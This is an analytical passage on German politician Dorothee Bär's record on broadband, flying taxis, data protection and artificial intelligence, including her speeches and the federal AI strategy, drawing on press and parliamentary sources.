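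*Schlagwort: Breitbandausbau*, a collection of reports by the news site netzpolitik.org, includes the criticism that the government repeatedly failed to pay out broadband funds quickly and to the right recipients. An interim count showed that Deutsche Telekom had received most of the subsidies. Margit Stumpp of the Greens said the programme was securing the former monopolist's revenue. Telekom's large share did little for competition, but it does not prove favouritism, since a company with a large existing network can often make the cheapest bid.

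The states also had to contribute. An expert named Schallbruch, quoted in The Local's *How Germany plans to zoom out of the digital slow lane* (2018), wanted the federal government to get firm commitments from them on where networks would be built and how good they would be. He compared the task to building the railways a century earlier. He expected Bär to struggle to coordinate the work, and she could not attach conditions to money that another ministry paid out.

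The transport ministry planned a state-owned company to help fill gaps in mobile coverage where operators saw no profit in building masts. *Schlagwort: Andreas Scheuer*, netzpolitik.org's collection on the transport minister, reports that the company was politically controversial and eventually received the approval it needed from the European Commission. The federal network regulator awarded the frequencies for 5G, the faster generation of mobile networks. Bär's listed contribution was to take part in a public dialogue on 5G, which could help with worries about new masts but did not affect which villages got them.

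### The flying-taxi interview

Flying taxis, the subject people most often associate with Bär, came up before she took office. On 5 March 2018, she gave an interview to *heute journal*, the evening news programme of the public broadcaster ZDF. The gaming site Mein-MMO, in *Federal Minister exaggerates*, describes it as an interview about digitalisation and broadband expansion. Bär argued that digitalisation meant more than fast internet everywhere and included what people could do with the technology, such as autonomous driving and flying taxis.

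ZDF then posted a short version on Twitter, which the German technology blog Basic Thinking reproduces. In the programme's wording, flying taxis were among the "topics that should really occupy us". Basic Thinking writes that Bär announced she wanted to introduce flying taxis in Germany. That seems to go further than what she had said, since she mentioned them as an example of a possible use, not as a plan.

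People quickly mocked Bär, suggesting that she had watched too much Star Wars or calling her a minister of daydreams. According to the Hannover Messe, her critics thought Germany had more urgent problems, above all its digital infrastructure. They had good reason to say this to Bär in particular, because she had spent more than four years as a state secretary in the ministry responsible for broadband, and the ministry was about to miss its own target.

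Bär defended herself in the newspaper *Welt*, saying that Twitter was not the cradle of innovation in Germany and that the reactions showed how much work lay ahead. She added that only politicians, journalists and psychopaths used Twitter anyway, which caused a second wave of outrage. Mein-MMO took the remark as a joke, and Bär kept tweeting. But her reply targeted the people laughing at her and did not address their point about coverage.

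Her original argument was better than her reply, since flying taxis were a real technology and German companies were among those developing it. *Flugtaxis* (Jetzke, 2018), a September paper for the Bundestag's office of technology assessment, described them as electric aircraft that take off vertically and are more like small planes or helicopters than cars. Volocopter, from Baden-Württemberg, was carrying out test flights in Dubai, and the Bavarian start-up Lilium had raised more than $90 million. Between 50 and 100 companies and other groups worldwide were working on similar designs.

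Jetzke nevertheless expected flying taxis to remain a niche. Experts' estimates of when they would arrive ranged from two or three years away to 2040. Under the law at the time, they would have had to operate from airfields, which would make them much less useful in a city. Aircraft that fly themselves would also need a powerful mobile network to communicate with each other and with the ground, so Bär's example depended on infrastructure that her critics accused her of neglecting.

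The FDP criticised Bär over flying taxis on two grounds. In a question to the government, the FDP-Fraktion (2018) called them a promising innovation and complained that Bär had talked about them while the necessary laws were missing. In March 2019, a year after the interview, the party's digital policy spokesman, Manuel Höferlin, said that Bär and the transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, should give everyone fast internet instead of posing for glossy photographs beside an Airbus flying taxi. The party pointed to slow fibre construction, mobile dead zones and confusion over 5G frequencies. The complaint about coverage was justified, but it applied far more to Scheuer than to Bär. There is also no sign that work on flying taxis delayed the broadband programme, which had its own funding.

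In June 2018 Bär and Scheuer signed a letter of intent with Audi, Airbus and the mayor of Ingolstadt to test flying taxis in the region. Scheuer said that they "aren't a vision any longer", the South China Morning Post's *Can cars fly* reports. According to Jetzke, however, the federal government had no concrete plans for landing sites or similar infrastructure that September. It later planned €14 million in development funding for 2020 to 2022. In a question published by the Deutscher Bundestag, members of parliament noted that the transport ministry had then awarded just €7.5 million in three grants, only one of them for flying taxis.

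People in the industry remembered the interview for longer. According to *Air Cab Hype* (Arnold 2021), Volocopter's staff still spoke of the "Dorothee Bär moment" in 2021. Three years later, the technology assessment office, TAB, reported that the first flying taxis were close to approval and commercial use. The two German pioneers, Lilium and Volocopter, had both filed for insolvency by the end of 2024, before gaining approval.

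## How Bär spoke about artificial intelligence

Bär defended flying taxis by saying that Germany should think about the uses of new technology as well as its cables. She made much the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in interviews and short speeches. Her audiences included employers, listeners of a technology podcast and AI researchers. Few people expect a minister to dwell on dangers in a welcome address, so their absence from any one speech means little.

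On 16 December 2018, a month after the cabinet adopted its AI strategy, the Berlin newspaper taz published an interview with Bär about AI by Harald Welzer and Peter Unfried. In the headline, she tells the interviewers that flying taxis are too much for their imagination. The list of topics below it begins with fears and also includes conservatism and the digital education of her children. Bär discussed fears again in both of her longer interviews in 2019.

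### Fear and the doubters

The Bavarian business association vbw (2019) interviewed Bär for the third issue of its magazine that year. She said that German basic research in AI was among the best in the world, but that Germans also had to use it instead of constantly putting their doubts first. Asked how she would encourage companies, she replied that the word should be "courage", and that Germany had to dare more and stop listening only to the *Bedenkenträger*, people who can always think of an objection.

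Bär thought most fears were vague and would disappear once somebody explained what a technology does in a particular case. Her clearest example was the care robot. In an October 2019 podcast, which Basic Thinking (2019) summarised, she said that the German word for it, *Pflegeroboter*, was "totally broken", that everyone had some vague fear, and that nobody wanted a robot at home. She thought people would lose this fear if they heard which tasks the machines do and how they support human carers.

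Explaining AI may reassure someone who imagines a machine replacing the nurse, but it can also make a vague fear more specific. In the vbw interview, Bär described a home in which kitchen appliances detect unusual use and the bed or carpet detects a fall. The system would report small deviations to children or neighbours and large ones to the emergency services. A pensioner who lives alone might welcome this and still want to know who else can see when she gets up at night. The interviewer had mentioned worries about both data security and jobs, but Bär addressed only jobs.

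Bär expected automation to remove mainly the exhausting, dangerous or monotonous work that nobody likes, leaving people free to do what they are best at, such as creative work and finding solutions for individual cases. She admitted that earlier industrial revolutions had brought child labour and other abuses, and she credited the trade unions with winning better conditions. But the one change to labour law she suggested would loosen a protection, the compulsory eleven hours of rest between working days. She considered this rule outdated because a mother might want to answer emails once her children are asleep. The change would help people whose jobs are already flexible but do little for a warehouse worker whose monotonous job disappears, and Bär did not say what that worker would live on in the meantime.

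The interviewer also said that Konrad Zuse built the first computer in the 1940s, a Fraunhofer institute developed the MP3 player, and Siemens was once good at mobile phones, yet foreign companies ended up with the business. Bär was convinced that Germany would be back for the "third wave" of digitalisation if it showed more courage. Fear is a poor explanation for the earlier losses, though, because hardly anyone in Germany was afraid of products like the MP3 player.

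In the same magazine's editorial, vbw's managing director Bertram Brossardt warned that Germany risked falling far behind the United States and China in AI patents. An article printed after the interview reported that Siemens and SAP were the only companies headquartered in Germany among the top applicants, and that the United States was also well ahead in venture capital. Bär, by contrast, said she would never claim that Germany was in danger of falling behind in digitalisation, and that half of all patents for autonomous driving came from Germany. Both patent claims can be true, because cars are a particular German strength, but hers is weak evidence of Germany's position in AI in general.

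Bär attributed the slow broadband expansion to misplaced trust in the market, a budget of "exactly zero euros" in 2013 and a shortage of construction capacity, and said that the government should have spent €80 billion at the time. She blamed timidity much more when she spoke about AI, and she kept this emphasis on attitude as research minister. In a speech published by the federal government, she told the Bundestag that the time for doubters was over and named AI first among the key technologies.

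### AI for people's benefit

In September 2020, Bär welcomed researchers to the 43rd German Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bamberg. In *Greeting Frau Staatsministerin Bär* (2020), she says it will be crucial to shape AI "for the benefit of people" and to strengthen the German and European economy. She gives the economy much more space, saying that every industry, from medicine and law to logistics, will change radically and that it is time to decide who will be at the forefront.

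She had been more specific about the benefits in 2019. Her favourite field was medicine, where she expected AI to help doctors analyse health data and choose treatments better suited to each patient. She also mentioned implanted chips that warn diabetics of low blood sugar, which she called a blessing for the parents of sick children. These are good examples because they show who benefits and how, although a blood sugar alarm doesn't necessarily need AI.

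Bär's greeting came closest to the subject of safety when she spoke about "explainable AI", methods that let people see why a system reached a result. A doctor who can see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, for example, can check it and overrule it. Bär praised Bamberg for investing in the field and said this laid the foundations for trustworthy AI made in Europe. She did not say when a company or authority should have to explain a system's decisions, or what should happen if it could not. The questions she gave the researchers to discuss were about opportunities: where AI could add value beyond automation, where technological leaps were possible, and which fields to focus on.

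### Data protection "like in the 18th century"

Bär's best-known remark on data protection appeared in the newspaper *Bild* on 5 March 2018, the day of her flying-taxi interview. She called for a "smart data culture", above all for companies, and said Germany's data protection was like that of the 18th century.

Peter Schaar, the federal data protection commissioner from 2003 to 2013, quoted the remark at the start of his article *Deutscher Sonderweg beim Datenschutz?* (2018). He was sure that a "smart data culture" did not mean collecting as little personal data as possible, which German law had required until then. He also reminded readers that control over one's own data is a basic right in Germany. The Constitutional Court recognised it in a 1983 ruling on the national census.

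Schaar's account of recent legislation is a bigger problem for Bär's claim. He writes that German officials slowed negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and fought rules they saw as obstacles for business. In his view, the law Germany passed in 2017 to accompany the GDPR weakened people's rights and went beyond the exceptions the EU allowed. Regulators also lost the right to inspect data processing inside hospitals and doctors' practices where an inspection might breach professional secrecy. Schaar therefore saw oversight weakening in medicine, the field from which Bär hoped for most, while she was calling the rules antiquated.

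She explained the remark to the journalist Klaus Lüber in *Surfing safely in the digital world*, an interview of 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. She compared Germany's data protection authorities to the patchwork of small and large states that made up the country in the 18th century. One federal state had often permitted what its neighbour viewed critically, she said, and this was "lethal" for innovation.

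This is a much better argument than the original remark. A company that wants to offer the same service throughout Germany has good reason to complain if regulators interpret the same law differently, and strict rules can be enforced uniformly. Schaar also worried about inconsistent rules, in his case because of national exceptions across the EU. But the explanation does not fit the *Bild* quotation very well, which was about how companies use data, not about disagreements between regulators.

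Bär also defended the GDPR. She said people should be able to find out who uses their data, when and for what purpose, and to stop it if necessary, and that the GDPR provided for all of this. This standard would have been a good answer to the vbw interviewer's question about data security a year later. In the interview with Lüber, she wanted to gather experience with the GDPR first and did not call for weaker rules, but she expected a thorough evaluation in 2020.

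The federal government did little about the patchwork. In June 2021 the Greens asked which reforms it was planning, given how much coordination the states' responsibility for data protection required. The government named none and replied that it was primarily up to the authorities concerned to find effective ways of making decisions. Bär had called those authorities' disagreements lethal three years earlier.

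Bär did not mention AI in either of her 2018 statements on data protection. Although AI systems learn from large amounts of data, she did not argue there that data protection was holding back AI in particular. She told Lüber that data security was not a major issue in predictive maintenance, where companies use sensor data to work out when a machine will need repair. If she was right, data protection was not much of an obstacle in industry, where she thought Germany was still well placed.

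### The risks she named

Bär made her most definite statements about risks in the October 2019 podcast. She said that over the next six to twelve months she would have to spend much more time on election manipulation, false news and deepfakes, which are videos, usually made with AI, that show people doing or saying things they never did. She also mentioned online hatred and the spread of violent footage, such as the livestream of part of the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman killed 51 people.

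According to Basic Thinking, Bär thought Germany could not solve many of these problems alone and that states should work together to get violent footage off the internet immediately. That May, New Zealand and France had already launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to stop the spread of terrorist content, and Germany had joined it. In 2021 the EU adopted a law that gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. This is close to what Bär had asked for, but the government did not include it among its examples of her work.

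Fast removal works better for the Christchurch video than for deepfakes, because a platform can search for copies of a terrorist video once it has identified it. With a deepfake, someone first has to establish that the video is false, and even then it may be legal satire. In practice, Bär responded to false news with education, which she offered through her Bundeszentrale für digitale Aufklärung from the following July.

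In the vbw interview, the podcast summary and the Bamberg greeting, Bär does not discuss people losing control of AI or AI that is more capable than people. She comes closest in her answer on jobs, when she says that people will be needed to check whether machines really do what they are supposed to do. She presents this as something people are good at, like creative work, and does not ask how they would do it if a system were too fast or too complicated to follow. The magazine's own article on AI mentioned systems that would equal or surpass human intelligence, but described them as science fiction from the perspective of the time.

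### The federal AI strategy

The government's AI strategy had much the same aims as Bär's speeches. The cabinet adopted it at the Potsdam retreat on 15 November 2018 to make Germany a leading place for developing and using AI. In an answer to the Greens in February 2019, the Bundesregierung (2019) named scientific expertise and the transfer of research into practice as the main priorities. It also wanted people to use AI for the common good, within ethical and legal limits.

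The research, economics and labour ministries led the work on the strategy. The labour ministry's part dealt with the fears about jobs that Bär wanted to dispel. An AI observatory would study how the technology was changing work and society, new centres in eastern Germany would support the transition, and companies would be able to try out AI in the workplace. To help hesitant firms, the economics ministry's network of centres for small and medium-sized businesses would send out "AI trainers", with a target of at least 1,000 contacts with companies a year.

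The government planned to spend €3 billion by 2025, but spending started slowly. The 2019 budget contained €61.5 million for the research ministry's AI measures, €29.9 million for the economics ministry's and less than €1 million for the labour ministry's. It blocked another €50 million until the ministries agreed on a joint plan. The total of about €142 million was a third of the yearly average needed to reach €3 billion over seven years. The budget also allowed commitments of €450 million for later years, so the low figure for 2019 did not mean the government had given up its target.

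When the Greens asked about criticism that the total was too small, the government replied that the German states and companies were also spending, and that most American federal funding was in the defence budget. The first point weakens the criticism only if Germany's states and companies spend more than their counterparts elsewhere. The critics had mentioned the research budgets of American and Chinese technology companies, so including German companies could just as well make the gap look larger.

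The Greens agreed that AI should serve the common good, but they found no convincing account of how the government would achieve this, and no clear priorities, deadlines or indicators of success. The government answered that AI was developing too quickly to predict which uses would matter most, so setting priorities would only narrow its options. That is a reasonable argument for funding many kinds of research, but a weaker one for not saying what the money should have achieved by a certain year. The government did set some numerical targets, such as 1,000 company contacts for its AI trainers and 50 model projects for the environment, but the number of contacts doesn't measure how many companies went on to use AI.

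The Greens also raised the risk of AI's electricity use, which Bär did not mention in her interviews or her Bamberg greeting. The government cited a study that assumed German data centres would use 17 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 14, but it had no figure for AI's share. It said it was taking growing energy use into account and wanted to promote AI that helps the environment.

In June 2020 the coalition raised the planned total to €5 billion as part of its pandemic economic package. Bär cited the new figure in Bamberg that September. In December 2020 the cabinet adopted an updated strategy, which gave more weight to fighting pandemics, to European cooperation and to the environment. The Greens had said the first version neglected the environment.

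Little evidence connects Bär with the content of either version of the AI strategy. When the Greens asked how the government would coordinate the strategy with its other digital plans and committees, the government's answer of February 2019 referred to the lead ministries and the Chancellery's special role, but not to her. The government saw no need for a new body to run the strategy. The sixteen examples of her work that it gave in 2021 include talks about its blockchain strategy and support for the computer games industry, but not the AI strategy. She may have influenced the AI strategy indirectly, because it was part of the Implementation Strategy, where the government credited her with steering and mediating. Her visible contribution was to promote the AI strategy in public, as she did in Bamberg.
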